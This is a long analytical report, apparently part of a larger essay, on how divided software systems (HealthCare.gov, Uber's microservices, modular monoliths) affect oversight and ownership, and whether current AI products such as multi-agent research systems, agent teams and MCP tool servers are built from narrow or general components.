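Suppose two people work directly on a server, with a weight of 1 each, and a third works on its surroundings, with a weight of 0.5. The total weight is 2.5. A system that finds the third person and one of the first two has a recall of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. If it also names someone who left last year, it has named three people, and its precision is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 50%.

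Sola's system reached 92.1% recall and 86.6% precision, compared with 54.8% and 77.4% for the unguided agent. Both systems nearly always found the right person when an item carried their name or a log showed they had created it. The difference came from items with neither, where Sola's system found 117 of the 123 people who worked on them directly and the unguided agent found 47. Each search with Sola's system cost about 63 cents, excluding the initial study of the organisation.

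This is good evidence that agents can recover much of what a neglected register has lost, at least in an organisation with about 70 people in its directory. The true recall may be lower, because the pool leaves out anyone both systems missed. The same model ran both systems' investigations and checked the evidence, so the checks may repeat the investigations' mistakes. Sola has a commercial interest in the result, and nobody has yet tried the system on a second organisation.

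The systems found 230 confirmed links between people and items, or more than two people per item. Many of those people had written some code or handled a ticket, but doing that work did not mean agreeing to answer for a failure. The agents can give a manager a well-supported list of the people involved, but someone with authority still has to choose from it, and the person chosen has to accept.

### HealthCare.gov

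The launch of HealthCare.gov, where Americans in most states buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, is an example of divided responsibility outside a technology company. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, opened the site on 1 October 2013. The site began to fail within two hours, and only six people applied and chose a plan that day.

CMS had awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies, according to a summary of an inspector general's report that beSpacific reposted. CGI Federal built the core of the marketplace. QSSI built the system people used to create accounts and a hub that checked their details against government records. Terremark supplied most of the computing capacity.

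In *HealthCare.gov*, a case study drawing on interviews with 86 people, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services judged the lack of clear leadership the most critical failing. Staff at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) named four different divisions when investigators asked which had led the project. When asked who had led it, several named positions that nobody held. In late 2011, the White House's chief information officer had recommended appointing a chief executive for the project. CMS eventually gave the role to its chief operating officer, whose existing job was already large, but it never formally announced the appointment, and staff said later that "the group sort of knew".

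The first bottleneck arose from how two components fit together. QSSI told the HHS Office of Inspector General that it had not known every visitor would have to pass through its account system. It had expected many people to browse plans with a separate "anonymous shopper" tool, which CMS postponed shortly before the launch. CMS officials said the tool would have required an account anyway. QSSI had therefore misunderstood somebody else's component and planned for too little traffic, and no single person was responsible for noticing the mistake.

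Formal approval did not fill this gap. Each main part of the system needed a signed authorisation to operate, in which CMS accepted the risks of running it. The account system received a full three-year authorisation in March 2013. But CMS never finished testing the whole site end to end, because the parts arrived too late. Before the launch, each contractor monitored its own system and could not see the others. When the site began to fail, CGI Federal and QSSI ran separate command centres in different states. One member of the rescue team recalled learning from CNN whether the site was working.

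Three weeks after the launch, the government appointed an experienced manager to direct the repairs. CMS made QSSI the systems integrator, responsible for coordinating the technical work, and brought agency and contractor staff into one command centre with shared monitoring. The site was working 42% of the time in early November and more than 90% by the end of the month. CMS kept the site's main parts separate and corrected the existing code instead of starting again.

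Thompson would see the integrator as an extra pair of hands with a well-defined duty. The HealthCare.gov rescue still had several layers of managers and advisers, which could easily have caused new confusion, but participants said it worked well. They also assigned work by skill, regardless of employer. Routinely working inside other teams' services blurred responsibility at Uber, but the people who crossed similar lines at HealthCare.gov shared one goal, one room and a daily list of priorities.

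The parallel with microservices is imperfect. HealthCare.gov's parts were large systems from outside companies, which CMS had to manage through contracts. One contract paid CGI Federal's costs plus a fixed fee, which gave the company little reason to keep costs down. Uber's ownership problems developed as a working system grew, while HealthCare.gov was new and had a deadline that CMS treated as immovable. Officials were still changing policy in 2013, which left developers too little time. Leaders also received many warnings but did not act on them effectively.

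Some of the faults would have caused trouble in a monolith too. For certain operations, CGI Federal's software queried its database more than 100 times when one or two queries should have been enough. Someone clearly in charge might have discovered this sooner, but the fault lay within one company's component. The speed of the recovery also doesn't show how much difference better leadership made, because in the same weeks CMS added engineers, computing capacity and monitoring tools, and postponed features it could not finish.

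## What did dividing software gain, and which repairs worked?

Uber had a great deal of trouble with its microservices, but it grouped them into domains rather than merging them back into a monolith. Separate services allow some things that a monolith doesn't. The problems are also harder to attribute to microservices than they seem, because large monoliths develop tangled code and unclear ownership too.

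### What separate services make possible

*Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications* (Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of infrastructure teams at Google, which found that developers usually divide a program for one of four reasons: to give each part only the computing power it needs, to stop a crash in one part from bringing down the others, to keep code from becoming entangled, or to release parts at different times.

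The last three also help with oversight. Suppose the kettle shop's gift-wrap code has a fault that slowly uses up memory. In a monolith, the fault would eventually stop the shop from taking orders, but if gift wrapping ran as a separate service, only that service would crash, and customers would go without gift wrapping until somebody restarted it. If a release contains one small change to one service, engineers know what to undo when something breaks. Separate services can also have separate permissions. If only the payment service holds the password for the card company's system, an intruder who takes over the gift-wrap service can't use it to charge anyone.

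None of this is automatic. A crash stays contained only if the order program can carry on without gift-wrapping, and a developer has to write and test the code for that. Ghemawat and colleagues say that only a fraction of microservice systems have such tests. Dividing software can also take a long time. Nuthalapati says Netflix finished its move in January 2016, after seven years.

The broadest evidence on the benefits comes from DORA, a Google research programme that studies how organisations deliver software. Its *Loosely coupled teams* reports that suitable team and system structures predict continuous delivery, the practice of keeping software ready for release at any time. In such a structure, a team can redesign its own system without permission from outside the team and finish its work without detailed coordination with other teams. These criteria don't depend on how many services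 a company has. Uber had thousands of microservices but would have met the criteria poorly in 2018, when a simple feature could require meetings with several teams.

*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about AI and draws on survey answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and over 100 hours of qualitative data. Google Cloud (2025) reports that teams with loosely coupled systems and fast feedback gained from AI tools, while teams with tightly coupled systems and slow processes gained little or nothing.

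This is an association, and well-run companies may be better at both designing systems and using new tools. The comparison also combines loose coupling with fast feedback, so it can't show how much each contributed. DORA studies how well teams deliver software, which is only part of oversight. A team could release a correction within minutes and still not know that its service was harming another.

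### Did division cause the failures?

Companies often adopt microservices because they are growing fast, so their later problems may be due to their size. Amazon's monolith had code with no clear owner years before anyone used the word "microservice". Gergely Orosz, an engineering manager in Uber's payments group, thought a company with thousands of developers would have problems with any design, including a monolith. In comments collected in High Scalability's *One Team at Uber is Moving from Microservices to Macroservices*, he recalled that one person had often built and maintained a small payments service. Newer services covered a whole business function and belonged to a team of five to ten engineers. He was speaking only for that part of Uber, and the company's total number of services was still growing.

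Chris Richardson, a consultant who trains companies to use microservices, goes further in *Microservices ate my application* (2025), arguing that organisations blame the architecture for problems caused by their own poor decisions and ignored warnings. He has a commercial interest in this view, but it fits much of the evidence on badly placed boundaries. He also concedes that even small mistakes with microservices can have far-reaching effects. If such mistakes do more damage with microservices than with another design, the architecture is part of the cause.

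Following one system as it is divided avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies. Lenarduzzi, Lomio and colleagues (2019), in *Does Migrating a Monolithic System to Microservices Decrease the Technical Debt?*, followed an Italian company with 50 developers as it moved five business processes out of a twelve-year-old bookkeeping program. Over 2,000 tax accountants used the program, and the company had at most four months each year to adapt it to new tax rules. The researchers measured technical debt with SonarQube, a tool that checks code against rules and estimates how long the violations would take to fix.

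The researchers fitted one straight line to total technical debt in the 20 months before the migration and another to a similar period after it began. The second line rose 90% more slowly. Debt jumped whenever the developers created a service, because they started by copying code from the monolith, and it fell as they cleaned up the copy. The second line therefore reflects both one-off clean-ups and ordinary growth. For maintainability problems, it accounts for only 16% of the variation, compared with 81% for the first line.

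At the same time, the company introduced continuous delivery and more tests, and its developers were better trained than before and took special care to write clean code. The same changes might have slowed the growth of debt in the monolith, where most of the business processes remained when the study ended.

The company thought the change was worthwhile because it might otherwise have missed the annual tax deadline. But development costs rose by more than 20%. Developers found each service easier to test, but testing how services worked together was much more complicated because they could no longer easily run the whole system on one computer. They also postponed 18 security tasks during the migration, compared with ten before it. For instance, they extended the monolith's login system to cover the new services instead of building the one their architect had planned. Dividing the program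 had created places to check permissions, but the developers still needed time to build the checks.

Paudel and colleagues found a different pattern at a Swedish financial technology company between August 2022 and December 2024. Debt density, the amount of debt relative to code, fell in the company's monolith and gradually rose across its 78 microservices. This doesn't flatly contradict the findings of Lenarduzzi and colleagues, who measured total debt. If a monolith grows by 10% while its debt density falls by 5%, its total debt still rises by 4.5%. Paudel and colleagues don't claim that either design caused its trend.

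*The Technical Debt Gamble* (2025), a case study of a system with over 100 microservices, suggests why debt might either rise or fall. Developers believe that shortcuts in one service will stay there, so they take on debt quickly and clear it quickly. If too much builds up, it can spread to other services through hidden dependencies, such as calls written directly into the code. Verdecchia, Maggi and colleagues (2024) studied a smaller application with 13 services in *Technical Debt in Microservices* and found that adding or removing a service had a similar effect on debt however many services there already were. This is mild evidence against the idea that each new service adds more debt than the last, at least at that size.

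Technical debt is a measure of code, so these studies can't show what causes outages and lost owners. How the failures happen is a better guide. Some can happen only when services are separate. A monolith with one database can undo a half-finished order, and all its parts run the same version. Ghemawat and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 serious upgrade failures in eight widely used systems, which found that two-thirds of the failures came from interactions between versions. Because the study looked at upgrades, the share among all failures must be lower. Unclear ownership and tangled dependencies also occur in monoliths, but dividing the software moves them to places where a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) can no longer detect a mismatch before release.

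### Companies that went back

Some companies decided the costs were too high. *From Microservice to Monolith* (Su, Li and Taibi, 2024) reviewed 32 sources and found four systems whose developers had merged their services back together. Cost was a reason in all four cases, but the underlying mistakes differed.

Developers at Amazon's Prime Video split a monitoring service into components, placing a boundary where the most data had to cross it. The components passed individual video frames to one another through online storage, and the service hit a hard limit at about 5% of the load the developers expected. Amazon says that merging the components cut infrastructure costs by over 90%.

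Istio, a program that manages traffic between microservices, was itself built as a set of microservices. Different teams worked on its control components separately, but the project always released them together as one version, so it had the overhead of supporting independent releases without ever making them. In *The Monolith Strikes Back*, Mendonça, Box and colleagues (2021) give a first-hand account of Istio's move to a monolith and note that there were still few industrial reports of microservices doing more harm than good.

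At InVision, a small team had to look after many code repositories, databases and programming languages, a structure that suited a much larger organisation. Segment had one service for each destination it sent customers' data to. It first kept all the services' code in one repository, where a single broken test held up every service. It then gave each service its own repository, and the services ended up using different versions of the shared libraries. An engineer quoted by Su and colleagues says Segment left its original monolith because a failure at one destination delayed the others. Su and colleagues instead list this poor performance among the reasons Segment returned to a monolith.

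These cases show that merging can work, but not how often companies need to do it. Of the 32 sources, 31 are informal, such as blog posts, and ten are about Prime Video. Su and colleagues point out that the articles report only improvements after merging. Amazon merged the parts of one service, not the whole company's software.

### Dividing the code without dividing the machines

Companies that merge their services don't have to give up modules. Ghemawat and colleagues argue that microservices conflate logical boundaries, which divide the code that developers write, with physical boundaries, which divide the programs that run, often on different machines. Parnas's advice to hide decisions inside modules concerned logical boundaries, and a single program can follow it.

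Under their proposal, the kettle shop's developers would write one program with order, stock, payment and delivery components, and each component could use another only through its interface. Software called a runtime would determine where each component ran. If the order and payment components ran in the same program, a request from one to the other would be an ordinary step in that program. If the runtime later moved payment to another machine, it would send the same request as a network message, without the developers having to rewrite anything.

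The runtime also releases all the components together. It moves customers gradually from the old version to the new one, but each request stays within a single version. A new order component could therefore never send an Irish postcode to an old delivery component that rejects it. However, both versions may read and write the same database, so the old delivery component might still come across an Irish address there. Ghemawat and colleagues leave open how to test such cases.

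They tried a prototype on a web application made of eleven microservices, at 10,000 requests a second:

| Version | Processor cores | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven ordinary microservices | 78 | 5.47 ms |
| Eleven components, running separately | 28 | 2.66 ms |
| Eleven components in one running program | 9 | 0.38 ms |

The paper's headline figures, up to 15 times faster and nine times cheaper, compare the first row with the last, where no physical boundaries remain between the parts. The middle row shows the gain from the new method while they still run separately. Most of that gain came from shorter messages, which are possible because all the components run the same version and so share a message format.

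Google's *Introducing Service Weaver* (2023) announced the software behind the prototype as an open-source tool for writing a modular monolith and running it as microservices. A sceptical blog review, also called *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications* (2023), described this as a big claim and noted that similarly ambitious attempts had often disappointed people. Ghemawat and colleagues acknowledge that one program may not be feasible if it is too big for a single team or if its parts need different release schedules. Uber was in this situation when it divided its monoliths. They also acknowledge that components on different machines can still fail or respond slowly, and that developers have to plan for this.

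An organisation that wants oversight has a further reason to choose the two kinds of boundary separately. Logical boundaries help people understand and change a system, while physical ones contain crashes and allow separate permissions, because parts of one running program normally share its memory and passwords. The shop could sensibly run stock and delivery together and keep payment separate. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) describes banking software that comes in two editions, one that runs the services separately and one that combines the same services into three programs.

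### Uber learns to switch services off

Uber has since tested how well its physical boundaries contain failures. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-year project covering more than 6,000 microservices. Uber runs its services in two regions and moves cities' traffic from one to the other when a region has trouble. Each region used to have enough computers for all of Uber's traffic worldwide, so about half of them were idle, although the company needed that much spare capacity for less than 20 hours a year. Uber decided to run less important services on the spare machines and stop them in an emergency. This would be safe only if the important services could work without the stopped ones.

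Many services could not keep working when a service they called failed. Engineers call such a dependency "fail-close", and one that lets the caller carry on "fail-open". Uber ranks its services in tiers by their importance to the business. Bansal and colleagues counted about 62 trillion calls in one week of 2025, and about half went from a more important tier to a less important one.

That figure overstates the danger. Three-quarters of those downward calls went to non-production services, such as test copies that may receive duplicates of real traffic. Among calls between production services, about a quarter went downward. But Uber also found 164 dependencies where a service would fail if a non-production one was missing. Of the 4,155 unsafe dependencies it found in total, some were accidents and others came from a habit of passing any error back to the caller.

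One program searched records of live calls for callers that consistently returned errors when a particular service failed, and identified 3,041 cases. Another checked the source code to see whether an error could pass through a service to its callers, and identified 1,114, including some on rarely used paths. Teams fixed the problems by changing the code, redesigning the service or promoting the less important service to a higher class. They promoted about 200 services whose old rankings had been too low.

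Uber then held drills in which engineers blocked a growing share of the traffic to less important services, up to 100%, and watched whether the important ones kept working. They ran about 43 drills on the live system and more than 70 on a test system. The live drills revealed problems that the tests had missed, such as slower responses from drivers at certain airports.

Uber checks new releases to stop unsafe dependencies from returning. Each new version of an important service first runs in a zone that receives 2% of a region's traffic. There, Uber blocks calls to less important services for five minutes and automatically withdraws the new version if it fails. The check caught three faults in about 51,000 releases over 45 days. Bansal and colleagues credit the earlier code analysis for the low number. It may also be low because five minutes of light traffic won't trigger a rare fault.

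On 26 January 2026, Uber had to use the new design in earnest. It moved traffic out of one region for about 17 hours at a busy time and stopped thousands of running services, many of which it restarted elsewhere. Core trip functions in its 100 largest cities were available an average of 99.97% of the time, the same as before. These are Uber's figures for one event, and a short failure in one city might barely change an average over 100. The project also excludes databases. Still, this is strong evidence that a company can stop failures from spreading between separate services, and a monolith offers no comparable way to shut down half the system while keeping the rest running.

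### What each repair needs

Failure drills have the best evidence of any repair here, but they took a lot of work. Uber's project took about 50 central engineers, and every product team had to fix its own unsafe dependencies. The project's leaders needed agreement from every part of the company, and each phase needed formal sign-off because a drill can harm real customers. The project also freed about one million of Uber's four million processor cores. A company that wanted drills only for oversight could not offer reluctant managers that saving.

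Limiting which services can call each other requires a central team that controls the software carrying messages between them. Uber can block calls worldwide within about 30 seconds, based on which service is calling which, and does so in emergencies and drills. A permanent ban on calls to less important services would have stopped about a quarter of the calls between its production services, so requiring callers to keep working without an answer was far more practical. When Uber finds an unsafe dependency, it keeps the less important service running in emergencies until the calling team has fixed its code. This protects customers in the meantime and makes clear that the calling team has to do the work.

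Catalogues with named owners are easy to start, but someone needs the authority to settle disputes and make a team accept responsibility for a service. They stay accurate more easily when software updates them, as at Instagram, or when mistakes have consequences. At Uber, a team whose service was ranked too low risked having it switched off in the next emergency, so it had good reason to correct the entry. Orosz's account suggests naming a team as owner where possible, since a service maintained by one person is left without a maintainer when that person leaves.

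A contract test checks, before a release, that a service still does what its callers rely on. The delivery team could write a test that checks whether the stock service reports a kettle's weight in grams, and the stock team couldn't release its changes if the test failed. Contract testing requires the power to block another team's release and the time to write tests for each connection. The tests that Tang and colleagues ran between Spark and Hive suggest that the method can find real problems. But it can't protect behaviour that nobody thought to test, so it would miss the double charge unless a developer had written a test for repeated requests.

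Tracing requires a rule that every team install the same recording code, and money to store the results. Orosz lists tracing among the tools that require "a lot of investment" at Uber's scale. Its value depends on how engineers use the records. Meta's traces often ended early and mainly helped people investigate after a fault, whereas Uber's analysis of live calls found thousands of unsafe dependencies that its teams could fix before the next emergency.

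Automatic retirement has the least support. Software could find services that nobody has called for months, warn their owners and delete them if there is no reply. The running costs would be low, but someone must have the authority to delete another team's work. Call counts alone are a poor basis for deletion, as Alibaba's rarely used services showed. Uber's drills suggest that it would be safer to block a service's traffic for a while and see what breaks before removing it. A month-long trial could still miss a job that runs once a quarter.

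## Are today's AI systems built from narrow services?

Uber needed its repairs because thousands of programs, written by different teams, depended on one another. An AI product built from many narrow AI services with separate developers could end up in the same position. Overseers would face a different problem with a product that runs one general model many times with different instructions. In late 2026, the best-documented systems are closer to this second kind. They do contain narrow parts, but many of those are ordinary programs that the model calls.

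### Four common designs

In a fixed pipeline, programmers decide the order of the steps and a model performs some of them. The kettle shop might have a program that finds the passages in the shop's policies most similar to each complaint, gives the complaint and the passages to a language model, and passes the model's draft to a clerk. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at Nvidia, calls this "code agency". The alternative is "language model agency", where the model chooses which tools to call and when.

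A router picks a component for each request. It might send "Where is my parcel?" to a small, cheap model and a threat of legal action to a large one. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default, with large ones as a fallback for difficult reasoning and safety-critical judgements. The router therefore affects safety, because if it misclassifies a legal threat as a delivery question, the threat goes to the weaker model.

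In the third design, a lead agent divides each request among helper agents and combines their answers. The fourth design is a large agent team, in which hundreds or thousands of agents work at once and may message each other.

Developers can combine these designs, for example by having a router pass difficult requests to a lead agent. But the designs differ in how much of the system exists before a request arrives. A lead agent may start two helpers for one question and twelve for the next, so a register could list the types of agent but not the individual agents that took part in a given case.

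### One question in Anthropic's Research feature

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes Research, a feature of the company's Claude chatbot, as it worked in 2025. Suppose a user asks which companies are building AI agents:

1. A lead agent works out a strategy and saves its plan to a separate memory. The system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the saved plan survives this.
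2. The lead agent starts several helpers, typically three to five, and gives each a part of the question, such as one industry.
3. Each helper searches the web, judges the results, refines its search and returns a list.
4. The lead agent combines the lists and decides whether to start more helpers.
5. When it has enough, a citation agent goes through the documents and the draft report to match claims with sources.
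6. The user receives the report.

Anthropic had to make the helpers' narrow tasks even narrower. Early lead agents gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One helper then studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each helper an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. These instructions serve much the same purpose as an interface between two microservices, but the lead agent writes new ones in ordinary prose for every request, and no engineer reviews them before the helper starts work.

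The helpers have broad abilities. In the version that Anthropic evaluated, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the helpers on Claude Sonnet 4, both general models. A helper that lists companies could also write a program or translate a contract if instructed to.

Permissions fall between narrow and broad. Research can search the web and a user's Google Workspace, which may hold private email and documents. Helpers can have different tools, so a developer could prevent the one that searches the web from accessing the email. But Anthropic's advice on tools is mostly about helping agents choose the right one, and it suggests that they first examine all the tools available. An agent that follows this advice will usually not open the email, though the advice wouldn't prevent it from doing so.

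Anthropic also divides the work for different reasons than software companies do. Google's developers wanted to contain crashes, separate code and release parts at different times. Anthropic's Research feature uses helpers because a single agent would run out of room for text and would have to search for things one at a time. Running helpers and tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. The helpers don't need to differ from one another to provide either benefit.

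Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a system of several agents about 15 times as many. Early lead agents sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question, so Anthropic added written rules: one agent for finding a simple fact, two to four helpers for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

Something similar happened more slowly at Meta, where teams could add services more easily than remove them. But the helpers stop when the question is answered, so fifty unnecessary ones waste money only once. An unnecessary microservice keeps running and may gain callers that make it hard to switch off.

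### Thousands of agents on one model

In September 2026, two companies reported discoveries by teams of AI agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents settled whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. The group that found the answer ran about 10,000 agents at once. They all used the same unreleased model, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also reports. They also had the same kinds of tools, including a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code.

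OpenAI divided the agents by question and does not describe giving them specialist roles. Some groups received versions of the problem that would lead to a proof and others versions that would lead to a disproof, and OpenAI encouraged them to try different approaches. It then used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and put them in new prompts. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, or roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

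With so many messages, the agents may well have divided the work further among themselves. But any roles they took on would have been temporary and would not have reduced what each agent could do.

OpenAI was still training the model during the project and switched the agents to a better version when one became available. Companies adopt microservices largely so that they can change one part at a time, but here one new release could change every agent on the team.

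The system did have one very narrow part, the checker for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. After 88 hours the agents had a proof, and another general model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours putting it into Lean. The checker has a narrow task, narrow ability and almost no permissions. It needs no knowledge of fluids, and a mathematician who trusts it doesn't have to trust any of the 10,000 agents. This strongly supports Drexler's idea that a simple component can check a powerful one, but it depends on the task having an exact standard of success, and the kettle shop has no program that could prove a reply to a complaint was fair.

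The second team searched DNA databases. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported Anthropic's announcement that its AI agents had found an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explain that the agents were instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and that they surveyed genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, across 1.9 billion protein clusters. Although the agents may have had different assignments, they were all copies of the same general product.

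Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company formed the research group to see whether "general AI models" could speed up such discoveries. Yoon and colleagues argue that ordinary search programs sort sequences by features that researchers chose in advance, so they miss oddities nobody thought to list. Claude found a new family of reverse transcriptases by reading the DNA directly and recognising an unusual pattern of repeats. A narrow detector for known enzyme types would have been much easier to test, but it would probably have missed this family.

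### Where the narrow parts are

Specialised AI models are nevertheless common. Meta alone hosted about 11,000 models for separate uses in 2022. In some newer systems, a general agent uses specialised models as tools. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* describes how Claude designed proteins that attach to a chosen target. Anthropic gave it about 16,000 words of instructions and access to established tools such as RFdiffusion, which generates protein shapes, and ProteinMPNN, which suggests sequences of amino acids that should fold into a given shape. ProteinMPNN is narrow in ability as well as task, so it can't be prompted to do unrelated work such as writing an email. Adaptyv Bio, the laboratory that tested the designs, rated Claude's skill at running such tools as expert level or better.

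Ordinary programs can also outperform general models at tasks that require precision. An Anthropic post on agents in biology describes a test in which several AI agents had to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. When the researchers added gget virus, a program that follows a fixed retrieval procedure, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

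Agents described as specialists can run on general-purpose models. Claude Science, a research product that Anthropic released in 2026, has what Anthropic calls a generalist coordinating agent, which can call on specialist agents. A separate reviewer agent checks citations and calculations. R&D World reports that the product runs on Anthropic's existing Claude models, so the specialists have particular jobs and tools but no specialised abilities. The Allen Institute, a research organisation, plans to develop a system with Anthropic in which separate agents would combine datasets, manage a store of knowledge and design experiments, though one general model could fill all of these roles too.

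Engineers have stronger reasons to insist on limits when a mistake could cause a blackout or a crash. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) review agents for power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. They write that developers often specialise agents by giving each a persona or a subset of the tools, for example to make one a coder and another a reviewer. Only the subset of tools narrows an agent's permissions, since a persona just narrows its task.

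*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a similar distinction. An agent that can only use a calculator has little power to act, even if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with many tools may be under closer control if it has to ask a person before using them.

Vehicle safety standards also limit the conditions in which a system may operate. A driverless shuttle might be allowed to run only on certain roads in dry weather, and have to stop safely if it starts to snow. This rule works regardless of what the shuttle's software can do, as long as something reliably detects the snow. Al-Refai and colleagues found that in all four fields, agents still lacked safety guarantees for unfamiliar conditions and made limited use of monitoring while they ran. Modular design is well established in these industries, but the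 AI agents now entering them don't necessarily have the same protection.

### The case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* makes the most detailed argument for building agents from narrower AI parts. It defines a small language model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, this included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

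According to the paper, an agent typically uses a tiny part of what a general model can do. Suppose the shop's refund assistant has to fill in a form in exactly the right format. Its developers write a long prompt to keep a general model to this one job, and the model may still occasionally get the format wrong. A small model trained on refund forms would be cheaper and probably more predictable.

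*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* reports that running a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion. It also estimates the share of model calls that small models could take over in three open-source agent systems: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. These estimates are judgements about the kinds of task involved, and the paper did not test them by replacing the models.

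If a share *p* of equally expensive calls moves to a model that is *k* times cheaper, the new bill as a fraction of the old one is

1 − *p*(1 − 1/*k*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *k* = 20, the shop would pay 43% of its old bill. If the small model were free, the shop would still pay 40%. The saving therefore depends much more on how many calls the small model can handle than on its exact price.

A specialised model also needs its own computers, which may sit idle when there are no refund requests, while a general model can handle many kinds of request on the same machines. The paper accepts that this could cancel the saving in some cases. A second objection is that a large model will always do better than a small one of the same generation. The paper rejects this because developers can train the small model for its task.

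The paper proposes that companies start with a general model and gradually replace it. They would record the agent's calls to the model, remove personal information, group similar calls, and train a small model for each group on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Drexler expected the reverse, that developers would join components that had always been separate. The proposal is much closer to how Amazon and Uber split their monoliths into services, and it could have similar consequences. A company that finds twelve groups of calls may end up with twelve models, each needing an owner, tests and retraining.

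Small models can also have broad abilities. To show that they are good enough for agents, the paper cites a family of models with at most 1.7 billion parameters that matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. Choosing a small model so that it can do little beyond its task would therefore give a developer less protection each year.

Both works on small models recommend a way to build agents, but neither measures how many products use small models that way. The laboratories' own accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe systems that depend mainly on large general models.

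### Pressures in each direction

Narrow models are cheaper, and any company would want to keep a refund assistant away from its payroll. But a company can limit the assistant's permissions without changing the model, just as the payment service refuses refunds over £50. Running many agents at once is faster, but those agents can be identical.

General models are far easier to start with. A new helper needs a paragraph of instructions, whereas a specialised model needs thousands of examples, which the company may not have until a general model has done the job for months. General models also improve without any work by the company. In its tests of Research, Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results by more than letting Sonnet 3.7 use twice as many tokens. A specialised model stays the same until somebody retrains it, which is a disadvantage in a competitive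 market, although Drexler saw this stability as a safety feature.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that competition would also favour agents, which are systems that act for themselves. Some people had hoped to make AI safe by building only tools, which give people information or predictions and leave the decisions to them. Branwen thinks tools will lose to agents because a tool has to wait for a person, who is slow and expensive, while an agent can act at once. He also thinks an agent can become more intelligent than a tool, because it can choose what data to collect, which calculations to run and when to look something up.

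For example, the kettle shop could use a tool that predicts sales from past records. If the shop has never sold kettles below £20, the records contain little information about sales at £18. An agent with permission to change prices could try £18 in one town for a week and find out. Branwen adds that the methods an AI system uses to choose actions in the world can also help it choose internal ones, such as how long to work on a problem.

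Research tasks fit the second part of the argument well. Older systems searched once and gave the model whatever passages best matched the question. Anthropic's helpers read the results and then decide what to search for next, and Anthropic says that a fixed sequence of steps cannot handle open-ended research. The virus database is a counterexample, because researchers already knew the correct procedure and agents did better once they had a fixed program that carried it out. The pressure to replace tools with agents is probably strongest where nobody can write down the steps in advance.

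Branwen's argument is about whether a system acts, not how broad its task is. A helper that chooses its own searches is an agent, but it can still have one bounded job. The argument is therefore a stronger case against fixed pipelines and tight permissions than against narrow tasks. Companies can still keep these limits. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that developers can make a very capable agent ask for approval at every step, though they will be less willing to do so if a competitor's agent doesn't have to wait.

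### How many tools and agents are there?

The tools around the models have multiplied quickly. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A tool server is a program that offers one or more tools through this interface. The kettle shop might run a server with one tool for checking stock and another for booking a courier. When an agent's software connects to the server, it retrieves a list of tools and passes their descriptions to the model. The model chooses a tool, the software sends the request, and the server returns a result.

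A tool server is therefore very similar to a microservice, except that its caller works out how to use it by reading a description. Counts of tool servers vary widely. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 17,630 listings from six marketplaces. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) used six registries and found 67,057. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the official public registry in August 2026. The studies used different lists, so their counts can't show how fast the total is growing. No single marketplace lists everything. Of the projects that Guo and colleagues found, 42% were in more than one marketplace, but only 7% were in four or more.

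Many listings are of little use, though the share depends on the standard. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) applied the strictest one:

| Study | Entries | Share that passed | What an entry needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 17,630 | about half | A real project, rather than a placeholder or an inactive copy |
| *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults* | 1,774 | 27% | At least five contributors and 100 changes, open issues and some sign of popularity |
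| Kraishan | 21,643 | 66% | Source code that the researcher could find and download |

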